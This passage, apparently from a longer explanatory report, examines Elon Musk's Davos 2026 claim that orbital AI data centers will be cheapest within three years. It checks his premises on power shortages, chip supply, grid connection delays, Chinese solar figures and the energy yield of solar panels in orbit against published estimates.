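# Elon Musk's Davos 2026 claim that orbital AI data centers will be cheapest within three years

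## What Musk said at Davos

An orbital data center is a set of satellites that carry computers for artificial intelligence (AI) or other work, run on their own solar panels, and exchange data with the ground by radio or laser. On 22 January 2026, Elon Musk said at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland, that space would become the cheapest place to put AI within two years, or three at the latest. His reasons concern electricity, sunlight, cooling and rockets, all of which engineers can quantify.

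Musk heads the companies that would carry out the plan. SpaceX builds the Falcon 9 and Starship rockets, operates the Starlink internet satellites, and went public in June 2026 at a value of more than $2 trillion. xAI, founded in 2023, develops the chatbot Grok. SpaceX bought it eleven days after the Davos session, and it became SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). Tesla makes electric cars and humanoid robots. It remains a separate company because merger talks with SpaceX failed in December 2026, according to *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026).

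### Data centers on the ground and in orbit

An AI data center on the ground is a building full of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026), a server holds four to eight GPUs, a rack holds dozens of servers, and a current rack draws about 120 kilowatts (kW). About 8,000 such racks make a facility of roughly one gigawatt (GW), or a million kilowatts. Van Berkel estimates that such a facility costs $35–60 billion to build, including $12–20 billion for computing hardware, and about $0.9 billion a year to run.

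The usual measure of a data center's size is its IT power, the electric power that reaches the computers. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) measures this power at the connection that feeds the processors, their memory and the local network switches. A satellite's solar panels must supply more than the IT power because the satellite also has to run its radios, steering and power electronics.

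These computers do two jobs, training and inference. Training creates a model. Software works through huge amounts of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that encode patterns in language. For a leading model, this takes several months of continuous computing on hundreds of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Inference uses the finished model, whose parameters stay fixed, to answer a user's question one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A single request occupies far fewer chips than a training run does, and chips that serve different users exchange little data.

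Most proposals would place the satellites in low Earth orbit, which extends to about 2,000 km above the ground. Starlink satellites fly at 500 to 600 km. In most orbits at that height, a satellite passes through the Earth's shadow each time it circles the planet and runs on batteries until it emerges. A sun-synchronous orbit passes near the poles and keeps a fixed angle to the Sun throughout the year. In the dawn-dusk version, the satellite follows the line between day and night and stays in sunlight almost all the time, which suits a data center meant to run continuously.

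### The remark and its date

Musk had never spoken at Davos before. He had called the meeting "boring" and the Forum an "unelected world government", and the organizers added him to the program at the last minute, according to *Elon Musk predicts robot-majority future in first Davos appearance* (Brezar, 2026). Larry Fink, chief executive of the asset manager BlackRock and interim co-chair of the Forum, interviewed him. Combs observed in *Elon Musk promises solar-powered satellites ... and casts doubt on aliens* that Fink, who called Musk "a great friend", avoided questions that might have challenged him.

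The conversation lasted about half an hour, and Fink turned to space after about 22 minutes, according to Rev's timed transcript, *Musk Speaks at WEF*. Musk talked about reusable rockets and then about how well solar panels work above the atmosphere. Fink asked whether anyone could bring that power back to Earth, or whether it would serve needs in space, "like building AI data centers". Musk didn't answer the question about bringing power to Earth, but called data centers in space "a no-brainer". After briefly explaining how they would stay cool, he told Fink that space would be "the lowest cost place to put AI". He expected this to happen in two years or perhaps three, "three at the latest". Fink said "Wow" and asked about the next 10 or 20 years, and nobody asked what "lowest cost" meant.

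Musk's forecast of two to three years points to a date between 22 January 2028 and 22 January 2029. Because he added "at the latest", it is fair to judge the forecast in January 2029. He gave a similar deadline when he repeated the forecast in February.

Published versions of Musk's remarks differ, but Rev, the World Economic Forum's own transcript and the report by PPC Land all give the key phrase as "lowest cost place to put AI", with the same two numbers. The Forum's transcript has errors elsewhere. It has Musk saying that electricity supply grows "10 percent, 4 percent a year", while Rev has "3%, 4% a year" and attributes the line to Fink. Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026) attributed a figure of 4–5% to Musk, and its headline quoted him as saying a sentence about where to "run AI data centres" that he did not say in that form. Musk also said that solar-powered satellites could scale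 to "I think, ultimately hundreds of terawatts a year". The Forum's transcript omits "I think, ultimately", a smaller error that changes the meaning more because it makes a remote potential read like a plan.

### The argument as four premises

Musk never set the argument out in order. He spoke about electricity some twelve minutes before the conclusion, in reply to a question about bottlenecks, and the point about cold began with an interjection of Fink's. Arranged as an argument, his remarks come to this:

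1. Electric power limits AI on the ground. Chip production grows exponentially and electricity supply grows slowly, so the industry will soon make "more chips than we can turn on", except in China.
2. A solar panel yields five times more energy in orbit. It has no night, no seasons and no weather there, and without an atmosphere in the way the sunlight gives about 30% more power.
3. Cooling in orbit is efficient. The solar panels face the Sun, and a radiator (a panel that gives off heat as infrared light) faces away from it, toward space at about 3 kelvin, or −270 °C.
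4. Full reusability will make launch cheap. SpaceX lands the lower stage of Falcon 9 but loses the upper stage on every flight. Starship should bring back both, which Musk hoped to prove in 2026, and this would cut the cost of reaching orbit by a factor of 100, to less than $100 a pound (about $220 a kilogram).

Therefore space becomes the lowest-cost place to put AI, by January 2028 or January 2029.

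Short accounts of the session tend to leave out most of this. *Live from Davos 2026*, the Forum's live blog (Markovitz, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026), gave very efficient cooling as the only reason for the low cost, though Musk spent more time talking about rockets and sunlight.

Musk's conclusion does not follow from his premises, even if every one of them is true. He claims that sunlight, cooling and launch are each cheap or plentiful for a data center in orbit, but his conclusion compares the total cost of that data center with the total cost of one on the ground. The argument also needs the premise that everything else an orbital data center requires costs less than these advantages save, which Musk did not offer.

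The premise about electricity is different because it concerns how much power is available and how soon. An operator who would wait years for a grid connection might pay more to compute in orbit. A power shortage on the ground makes orbit the cheaper choice only if it raises the cost of ground-based computing above the cost of computing in orbit. Musk also told Fink that a square of solar panels 100 miles on a side could supply the whole United States, and said high tariffs on solar equipment were holding back its use. By that account, the shortage comes at least partly from policy, which can change within three years.

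The three-year deadline depends mostly on Starship reducing launch costs. Sunlight and the cold of space are the same every year, so they cannot explain why orbit would become the cheapest option by 2029 when it was not in 2026. Musk also said that SpaceX would be launching solar-powered AI satellites "within a few years", which leaves little time between the first launches and the point when the satellites become cheaper than any data center on the ground.

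### What the argument leaves unstated

Musk did not say which cost he meant. If he meant the yearly electricity bill, orbit is cheaper because sunlight is free, but van Berkel puts that bill at only about $0.6 billion a year for a 1 GW facility that costs $35–60 billion to build. If he meant the full cost of a given amount of computing, the total includes chips both in orbit and on the ground, so a saving on power or cooling changes it much less. "Lowest-cost" might be true by one measure and false by the other.

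Musk also did not say at what scale orbital data centers would be cheapest by the date he named. Scale matters because building ten satellites cheaply does not show that 10,000 can be built cheaply, and Turyshev calculates that 1 GW would take 10,000 working satellites, before spares, at 100 kW of IT power each. The "hundreds of terawatts" cannot be meant for 2029, because even 100 TW is 200 times the 500 GW that Musk gave as average US electricity use. He gave a more definite figure a few days later in a memo on SpaceX's purchase of xAI, writing that a million tons of satellites a year could add about 100 GW of AI computing capacity annually, as GovCon Wire reported. Even that far exceeds expected demand in projections cited by van Berkel, which put the capacity added in 2030 well below 100 GW for training and for inference alike.

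Some kinds of AI work suit orbit better than others. Turyshev distinguishes processing data that satellites collect, computing inside a communications network already in orbit, and general computing for users on the ground. Only general computing competes directly with ordinary data centers, and it has to send its results down to Earth. Van Berkel compared the networks that could link 8,000 satellites with those inside a building and concluded that inference in orbit may be feasible, but that training the largest models there is unlikely to be competitive. Musk did not say at Davos whether he meant training or inference, but the February memo explicitly mentions training, so he seems to intend both.

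Musk gave a price per pound for launch but not for building the satellite, which needs solar panels, radiators, thrusters, communication equipment and a structure that survives launch. Turyshev's test for whether orbit can compete compares the total cost of launch, building the spacecraft, the link to the ground, and operations with the cost of infrastructure on Earth. Of these, Musk gave a figure only for launch, and he may not have had the others. In February 2026, Jackie Flynn Mogensen of *Scientific American* reported that SpaceX had offered few details and that the form of the satellites was still unclear.

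Musk also did not say how long the chips would last. Van Berkel gives satellites in low Earth orbit a design life of about five years, after which they burn up in the atmosphere with everything on board. On the ground, a technician can replace a failed processor the same day, and the operator can keep the building and its power supply when newer chips arrive. Musk's memo lists as an advantage that the satellites would have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs", but nobody could reach them to make repairs. A chip that works for five years costs half as much per year as the same chip working for two and a half, so any cost comparison should include chip lifetime.

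### Possible, cheapest, or most of it

Press reports of the session often changed Musk's claim. pv magazine's *Musk at WEF* quoted the "lowest cost" sentence correctly, but its headline described space-based data centers as "possible" in two to three years. *Elon Musk at Davos 2026*, the Forum's summary by Akram (2026), described them as "economically viable within a few years". That is stronger than "possible" but much weaker than "cheapest", because a business can cover its costs without having the lowest costs in its industry. Fortune (2026) instead made a claim stronger in its report on a February podcast interview. Musk had said in the interview that space would be "the most economically compelling place to put AI" in 30 to 36 months, but the article opened with the forecast that AI would become mainly a space-based business by the start of the next decade.

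The easiest of these claims to establish is that orbital computing is possible. One satellite that runs a modern chip and returns useful answers would prove it. Turyshev considers processing satellite data in orbit a credible early use. It could succeed without being cheaper than data centers on the ground, because its benefit is reducing the data sent to Earth.

Musk said at Davos in 2026 that orbit will be the cheapest place to run AI data centers within three years. Testing that claim requires comparing the cost of the same computing work in orbit and on the ground, so a demonstration satellite cannot settle it, however well it performs.

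Even if orbit were cheaper, Musk's prediction that most AI will run there might not come true, because owners of existing data centers will keep using what they have already paid for, and rockets and factories can deliver only so many satellites a year. The prediction could also come true without a cost advantage. In the February memo, which Fortune (2026) quoted in its report on the xAI purchase, Musk called space-based AI "obviously the only way to scale" in the long term. If power on the ground ran out, companies that wanted more computing would have to go to orbit even at a higher price. His premise about scarce electricity therefore supports this prediction better than it supports the one about cost.

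## Whether electric power limits AI on the ground

Musk argued that chip output was growing exponentially while electricity supply was growing by at most 3 or 4% a year, so the industry would have chips it could not switch on, "maybe even later this year". By December 2026, there was enough evidence to check this prediction.

### Chips grow fast from a small base

Chip production has grown about as fast as Musk said. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the five biggest designers had delivered some 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. The computing capacity they add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that total capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

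The chips' need for electricity grows more slowly than their computing power, because each generation does more work per watt. Efficiency improves by about 40% a year, so 2.6 times the computing takes about 1.9 times the power. Ostrovsky (2026) likewise estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data centers' power needs roughly double each year.

The doubling and the 3 or 4% growth apply to very different totals, so the doubling is less overwhelming than it looks. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. In its central projection, data centers need about 76 TWh more each year until 2030. Growth of 3 or 4% in the national total would add about 120 to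 160 TWh in one year, so even the slow growth Musk described would cover that need if nobody else wanted the extra electricity.

Other users also want more electricity. Smith and colleagues compare their projection for data centers with a national forecast from the body that oversees grid reliability, and data centers account for only a third of the expected growth in demand through 2030. Total demand is expected to grow about 5% a year. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), US electricity use last grew that fast between the 1950s and the 1970s, when households were buying their first air conditioners and dishwashers. It hardly grew from 2005 to 2023, so utilities have little recent practice in expanding quickly.

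The United States is still adding generating capacity at a record rate. Live in the Future's *America Is Adding 86 Gigawatts of Power This Year* (2026) cites the federal Energy Information Administration's figure of 86 GW planned for 2026, but counts only 7 GW of that as able to run at night. Solar farms also supply much less than their rated capacity. At a sunny site, average output is roughly 20–25% of the rated maximum, a ratio called the capacity factor.

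### Whether chips stood idle in 2026

Some chips already stood idle in 2025, so Musk was extending a real problem into the future when he spoke in January 2026. In autumn 2025, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", TechRadar reported. He lacked "warm shells", buildings ready to house the hardware, so his complaint was about construction as well as electricity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, had already described the largest cloud companies as unable to power the chips they owned.

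By May 2026, however, chip production had replaced power as the tightest limit on new computing capacity, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, a report from CNAS, another Washington think tank. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Its production lines for the most advanced AI chips ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100% since late that year, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. Memory chips were also in short supply, and the price of some rose more than 600% in 2025. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so neither shortage could end quickly.

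A week before the Davos session, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that the bottleneck was his company's silicon, "not the power consumption". Two weeks after the session, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed: "Right now, again, it's chips." Musk named both chips and electricity as the limit in January. On 6 January he said his companies had two choices, "Hit the chip wall or make a fab" (a chip factory). On 5 February he said he had asked TSMC, Samsung and Micron to build factories faster.

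Some of these sources have a stake in the answer. Wei sells the scarce chips, and CNAS uses the scarcity to argue against exporting chips to China. But Altman buys chips and has complained about power too, and Smith and colleagues, who have no such stake, also say the supply of silicon limits the market.

Rental prices are weak evidence that chips, rather than power, are the main constraint. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported in spring 2026 that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, cost around 30% more than in November. Customers rent chips that are already plugged in, so a shortage of either power or chips would push up rents. The competition for silicon and memory is stronger evidence, since companies would be unlikely to pay so much for parts of chips they could not run.

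A power shortage may not leave chips unused because, as CNAS points out, a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips. Epoch AI's widely quoted figure for AI's power capacity, about 30 GW at the end of 2025, doesn't show how many chips were running. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips sold by their rated power, and then by 2.5 to account for cooling and other equipment, so the figure counts idle and running chips equally.

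*Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites two data centers in Santa Clara, California, that may stand empty for years while they wait for electricity. The lack of power is a loss to the buildings' owners, but chips can go to another site.

On this evidence, Musk's prediction for 2026 was wrong for the industry as a whole, though some places were still short of power. In November, Epoch AI wrote that most leading AI companies still wanted more chips than they could get. Power could yet become the main limit. Wei expected chip supply to catch up with demand only in 2027, and Altman said the bottleneck "goes back and forth". But while chips are the limit, moving them to orbit adds no computing capacity, because a satellite needs the same chips as a data center on the ground.

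### Power at a given place and date

A data center operator needs power that can reach the site, at the hours of highest demand, by the date the chips arrive, so yearly energy is the wrong measure of whether AI has enough electricity. Data centers use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), but they cluster in a few places. A region can generate plenty of electricity over a year and still lack a power line to a particular building, or have no spare power on the hottest afternoon in August.

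Turyshev therefore converts energy into average load. One TWh spread over the 8,760 hours of a year is an average load of 0.114 GW. The Berkeley laboratory earlier projected that US data centers' annual electricity use would rise from 176 TWh in 2023 to between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, which would add 3.4–9.2 GW of average load every year. Its 2026 update projects 464 TWh for 2028, in the middle of that range, and 649 TWh for 2030, or between 521 and 843 TWh if all the uncertain assumptions are wrong in the same direction. The central figures amount to 8.7 GW of added average load a year.

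Grid connections have to be larger than the load because data centers keep spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use about half of the capacity they reserve from the grid, which would mean the US needs 17.4 GW of new connection capacity a year. EPRI, a research institute of the electricity industry, similarly projects in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) that data centers will use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030. The Berkeley projection starts from expected chip shipments and does not model limits on the grid, so it estimates what data centers would use if they could get the power.

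Turyshev also gives a formula for how much new generating capacity an added load requires:

added capacity = added average load × the larger of 1/(χ × CF) and 1/(χ × LF × CC)

CF is the capacity factor, CC is the share of rated capacity that the grid can count on at its peak, LF is the data center's average load divided by its peak load, and χ is the share of the power that can get to the site in time. A total in TWh does not show how much capacity is needed to meet the peak or how much of the power can reach the site. Suppose, for illustration, that a data center draws a constant 1 GW and that solar panels have a CF of 25% and a CC of 10%. Meeting the data center's yearly energy use takes 4 GW of panels, but meeting its demand at the grid's peak takes 10 GW. If only half the power can reach the site in time, the requirement rises to 20 GW.

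In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, CSIS put the wait for a grid connection at up to seven years. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives 7–10 years for several metropolitan areas. The median time to connect a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress.

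The queue itself causes much of the delay. A grid operator simulates how each new project would change power flows at peak demand to work out which lines and substations need upgrading. It generally studies projects in order of arrival, however speculative, and when one drops out, it may have to redo the studies of those behind it. Developers have withdrawn 72% of their requests since 2000. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, almost five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of that as phantom data centers.

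Power equipment is also slow to arrive. Suppliers quote three to five years for one type of bushing, a small part that large transformers cannot ship without. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have full order books for three to four years on their main product lines, and gas turbines also take several years. Buyers now pay deposits of 10–15% to hold a place in the queue for on-site power systems.

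Even so, most of the data centers that were really due in 2026 stayed on schedule. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, tracks construction through permits and satellite images. Over six months, Knuhtsen and colleagues at the firm changed their forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for the largest cloud companies' own North American sites and by less than 5% for rented ones. The firm sells this forecast and so has an interest in promoting it, but its explanation is plausible. It says that most of the projects others counted as canceled had never ordered equipment or secured a connection. Long waits are a bigger problem for a developer starting from nothing in 2026 than for one who joined the queue years ago.

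### Musk's figures for China

Musk said the shortage did not apply to China, which he said could produce 1,500 GW of solar panels a year and was installing more than 1,000 GW a year. He divided the second figure by four or five to allow for night and weather, which gave about 250 GW of steady power, half of average US consumption.

Musk's installation figure is about three times too high. China's National Energy Administration counted about 277 GW of new solar capacity in 2024 and about 315 GW in 2025. By Musk's method, 315 GW gives 63–79 GW of steady power, between an eighth and a sixth of US consumption. He may have confused the yearly addition with the total. Rogelberg reports that Global Energy Monitor's database lists about 1,118 GW of solar farms in China, including projects not yet built. The 1,500 GW figure is what factories could make in a year, not what is installed.

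His broader point still holds after the correction. China has nearly four times as much solar power in operation as the US, and it adds more every year than the US has in total, even counting planned American projects (about 238 GW). But China's exception weakens his premise, because if one country can build power as fast as it needs, the limit elsewhere is how fast people build, which governments and companies can change.

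### A hundred miles of solar panels

Musk's proposed square of solar panels, 100 miles (160 km) on a side, is about the right size to power the United States. Sunlight in the southwestern deserts averages roughly 250 watts per square meter over day and night. If panels convert a fifth of that to electricity and cover two-fifths of the ground, leaving room between the rows, each square meter of land yields about 20 watts. The square's 25,600 square km would therefore produce about 510 GW on average, slightly more than the country uses by Musk's figure.

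That figure is an average over the year. The country would still need batteries for the night, reserves for winter and lines to carry the power, and Musk himself said that nobody would want all the panels in one place. But the claim is correct about land, and data centers need far less power than the whole country. The growth that Smith and colleagues project between 2024 and 2030 comes to about 52 GW of average load. At 20 watts per square meter, supplying it would take a square about 51 km (32 miles) on a side.

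If a small corner of Utah or Nevada could power the country, sunlight is not what limits AI on the ground, which is hard to reconcile with the case for orbit. Musk blamed tariffs, and there is evidence to support him. Rogelberg reports import taxes of up to 3,500% on solar equipment from four Southeast Asian countries since 2025. She also cites evidence from a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that solar tariffs raised energy costs and slowed the adoption of solar power. President Trump's freeze on approvals for large wind and solar projects on land has held up thousands of megawatts more, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. A government can reverse tariffs and lift a freeze faster than anyone can build a fleet of satellites.

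Musk told Fink that SpaceX and Tesla were separately working toward making 100 GW of solar panels a year in the US, and that this would take about three years. Rogelberg cites press reports that Tesla was in talks in March 2026 to buy $2.9 billion worth of solar equipment from Chinese suppliers. In American deserts, 100 GW of panels would supply 20–25 GW on average, more than twice the 8.7 GW of load that US data centers are likely to add each year. So if Musk meets his factory target, there will be enough panels to power new US data centers on the ground by the time he expects orbit to be cheapest. The same panels would produce more power in orbit, but they would have to be launched first.

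### What orbit would avoid

A defender of Musk can accept all this and reply that the hard part is installing and connecting panels, not making them. An American developer has to find land, get permits, wait for a grid connection and deal with neighbors' objections, none of which a satellite requires. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) lists avoiding such delays as one of the real advantages of orbit.

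A campus that the developer STACK is building for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how much such delays can matter. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed it through public filings. The developers planned to run it on two gas plants of its own, each with a proposed cap on nitrogen oxide emissions just below 250 tons a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments. In April 2026 Oracle gave up the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which are cleaner but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. In June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029.

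A two-year delay on a well-funded project is serious, and orbit would avoid it, but this case is less typical than it sounds. Lawmakers in at least 12 states had proposed bans on new data centers by April 2026, but the places that came close to adopting one had almost no data centers planned. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. When a large company meets resistance, it usually moves the project to another county. Orbital data centers also need permits. SpaceX had to ask the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites, to approve its constellation of up to one million data center satellites, and its factories and launch sites can also face local opposition.

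### Ways around the grid

Operators who cannot wait for a grid connection already have other choices, and orbital data centers have to compete with those too. Gas has been the quickest. According to Works in Progress, xAI's Memphis data center could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines on the site. Ostrovsky says the company brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites a study by the research firm Cleanview in which a third of planned US data centers would generate their own power, mostly from gas.

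The gas turbines in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls, and researchers at the University of Tennessee found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after the turbines were installed. New turbines are also hard to get, so developers have turned to fuel cells, rented generators and older machines. Some are paying utilities to build for them. Meta, for example, is covering the whole cost of a dedicated power plant in a deal with Entergy.

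Solar panels with batteries avoid the pollution and the wait for turbines. If the panels have a capacity factor of 25%, supplying 1 GW day and night takes at least 4 GW of panels, about 50 square km of land, and some 14 GWh of batteries for a 14-hour night. Cloudy weeks require more panels and batteries, or a backup gas plant. Ostrovsky notes that today's battery systems discharge within a few hours, so an operator has to buy several times as many to last until morning. Parrack and Moorhouse think companies could expand off-grid supply from gas, solar and batteries as fast as they add computers, though at a higher price, so they do not regard the power shortage as a fundamental limit.

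The cheapest way to supply more power may be to use the grid's existing spare capacity. Engineers size a grid for the few hours of highest demand in a year, so much of it sits unused the rest of the time. If data centers cut their yearly consumption by only 0.25%, by partly shutting down during those hours, the US grid could serve 76 GW of new demand, according to Ostrovsky. That cut is equivalent to switching off a single data center for 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky cautions that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Training runs are hard to pause because all their chips work in step. Answering users' questions is more flexible, because an operator can send requests to a region with power to spare. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that advisers to the US energy secretary see such shifting as useful but no substitute for new, dependable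 supply.

Ostrovsky says American electricity production will "probably" keep up with data centers, reasoning that anyone who can afford the chips can afford the power. That argument is about money, so it is less reassuring to a developer who needs power by a particular date.

### Fast power and cheap power

Waiting for power is expensive because the idle chips are expensive. Van Berkel's 1 GW facility contains $12–20 billion of computing hardware and uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers last about five years. If they lose value evenly, a year spent waiting for power wastes a fifth of the hardware's value, or $2.4–4 billion, which would pay for four to seven years of electricity. An operator with chips in a warehouse could pay double for power for five years, at an extra cost of $3 billion, and roughly break even if the power arrived a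 year sooner. CSIS found that developers do care far more about how soon they get power than about what it costs.

A power shortage adds little to the cost of computing on the ground. By the same figures, the extra $3 billion over five years is 5–9% of the $35–60 billion it takes to build the facility. To be the cheapest place for AI, orbit would have to cost less than that slightly higher total. Operators in a hurry might pay more for orbit, but only if SpaceX could deliver a satellite sooner than they could get a gas turbine.

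## How much more a solar panel yields in orbit

Deserts have enough sunlight and land to power AI, so the case for orbit depends on the same solar panel producing far more energy there than on the ground. Musk said it would produce five times as much, "maybe even more than that", according to pv magazine.

### The factor of five

Manufacturers rate a solar panel by its output under 1,000 watts of sunlight per square meter, roughly what reaches the ground at noon under a clear sky. Above the atmosphere, sunlight carries about 1,361 watts per square meter, so a panel that faces the Sun in orbit can produce 36% more than its rating. If it is in sunlight 95% of the time, as Parrack and Moorhouse assume, its output averages 29% above its rating, which agrees with Musk's "about 30%".

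On the ground, night, season, weather and a low Sun all reduce the capacity factor, so the gain in orbit depends on the site:

energy in orbit ÷ energy on the ground = 1.3 ÷ ground capacity factor

| Site on the ground | Capacity factor | Gain in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny desert, panels that turn to follow the Sun | 33% | 4 times |
| Good sunny site | 25% | 5 times |
| Cloudy northern site | 11% | 12 times |

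Musk's figure is therefore right for a good site. At Davos, he divided China's solar capacity by four or five, which assumes a capacity factor of 20–25%. At that capacity factor, a panel in orbit yields 5.2 to 6.5 times as much as one on the ground.

Other published figures differ mainly because they compare orbit with different sites on the ground. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), by Google researchers planning a test of orbital computing, gives a gain of up to eight times over a panel at middle latitudes, which corresponds to a ground capacity factor of about 16%. Parrack and Moorhouse give three to five times, but they apply ground capacity factors of 20–30% to the 1,361 watts per square metre above the atmosphere. Those factors are defined relative to a panel's rated output at 1,000 watts per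 square metre, so their inputs should give about 4 to 6.5 times.

For most AI work, orbit should be compared with a sunny site such as Arizona, because a company willing to put its computers in orbit could also put them there. A solar panel in orbit yields four or five times as much energy as one at such a site. The larger gains matter only to someone who has to generate solar power in a cloudy country.

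### An orbit that is almost always sunlit

Satellites in most low orbits pass through the Earth's shadow, although Musk said of space that "it's always sunny". Turyshev calculates that a satellite at 550 km spends up to 35.6 minutes of each 95-minute orbit in shadow. A panel there generates power only 63% of the time in the worst case, and its yield drops from five times that of a panel at a good ground site to about 3.4 times.

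The satellite also needs larger panels to charge its batteries while the computers run. Parrack and Moorhouse count about 30,000 charging cycles in five years. Deep discharges would wear out a battery long before that, so designers use only part of its capacity. Turyshev's survey of the technology gives a range of 30% to 80%.

The dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this because the Earth bulges at the equator. The extra mass pulls unevenly on a satellite in a tilted orbit, which slowly turns the plane of the orbit. *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame* (Cooper and Nikas, 2026) shows that at 550 km, a tilt of 97.6° to the equator makes the plane turn by just under one degree a day. The Sun moves against the stars at the same average rate, so a plane that starts facing the Sun keeps facing it.

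The match is imperfect because the Earth's axis is tilted by 23.4°, so the Sun moves north and south over the year. Near one solstice, the Sun is only about 58° above the plane of the orbit, but it must be at least 67° above to light the whole orbit at 550 km. A dawn-dusk satellite at that height therefore passes through the Earth's shadow for part of each year. According to Cooper and Nikas, the 650 km orbit that Google proposes is in sunlight 96.2% of the time, which leaves 338 hours of shadow a year. By their formula, the longest eclipses last about 20 minutes per orbit.

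Turyshev treats the time in shadow in a 600 km dawn-dusk orbit as practically zero and includes no battery in his main example. Allowing for a 20-minute eclipse would carry only a small penalty. By his formula, a battery to cover it would add about 3 kg per kilowatt of IT power. An operator could instead switch off the computers in shadow and lose about 4% of the year's work.

Satellites can avoid Earth's shadow by flying higher. Cooper and Nikas calculate that SpaceX's figure of more than 99% sunlight requires an altitude of about 1,110 km, and that eclipses can disappear above about 1,400 km. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes 1,600 km for this reason.

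At those heights, a satellite spends less time in shadow but receives more radiation, which wears out its solar cells faster. Turyshev estimates that electronics at 1,200 km receive two to four times the dose they would at 600 km.

### Panel area and wear

Turyshev works out how much panel a satellite needs for one megawatt (MW) of IT power. He starts from panels that deliver 300 watts per square meter in full sunlight and then allows for each loss:

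| What the panels must cover | Total area (square meters) |
|---|---|
| 1 MW for the computers | 3,330 |
| 25% more for conversion losses, pumps, radios and steering | 4,170 |
| 8% lost between the panels and the satellite's main power line | 4,530 |
| 5% of the time without sunlight, and losses in the battery | 4,790 |
| 15% less output at the end of the satellite's life | 5,640 |

The result is about four-fifths of a soccer field for each megawatt, or 5.6 square km for a gigawatt.

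His 300 watts per square meter falls between two other estimates. Van Berkel assumes that panels convert 30% of the sunlight and deliver about 400 watts per square meter, which would give a Starlink V3 satellite with 250 square meters of panels 100 kW. Parrack and Moorhouse use specifications for the same satellite that give 50.4 kW from 257 square meters, or 196 watts per square meter. They assume cheaper silicon cells that convert 20%, and subtract more than a quarter of the output for wiring, heat and gaps between cells. Van Berkel treats one V3 satellite as roughly equal to one 120 kW rack on the ground, but at 50 kW each, it would take more than two satellites to supply as much power as the rack uses.

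Fast protons and electrons also damage the crystal structure of a solar cell, so its output falls each year. Parrack and Moorhouse assume that silicon cells lose 8% a year, which leaves 66% after five years. To still have full power then, the satellite must start with 1.52 times the panels it would otherwise need. This 34% loss is above the 5–25% range that Turyshev considers. With Parrack and Moorhouse's panels and rate of wear, and Turyshev's 25% allowance for the satellite's other needs, one megawatt takes about 10,200 square meters of panels, nearly twice Turyshev's figure.

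There is little evidence for this rate. Parrack and Moorhouse cite measurements from small satellites at about 500 km, whose silicon cells lost 10–15% in the first six months. Those cells had very little protective glass, so better-covered ones should last longer, though glass adds weight. At 8% a year, a panel in orbit would fall from five times the output of one on the ground to about 3.3 times by the end of its fifth year.

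### The price of panels that survive

Satellite builders have traditionally limited wear by using triple-junction cells, which stack three materials that each absorb a different part of the sunlight. Parrack and Moorhouse report that those on Gaofen-3, a Chinese satellite, lost only about 0.18% of their power a year. Such cells cost roughly $50–100 per watt, at least 100 times as much as commercial silicon cells, which cost $0.20–0.50 per watt.

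At that price, a fivefold gain in energy doesn't justify using triple-junction cells for a data center. The cells alone would cost at least $53 billion for a steady gigawatt, which is within the $35–60 billion that van Berkel gives for a complete 1 GW facility on the ground, including chips.

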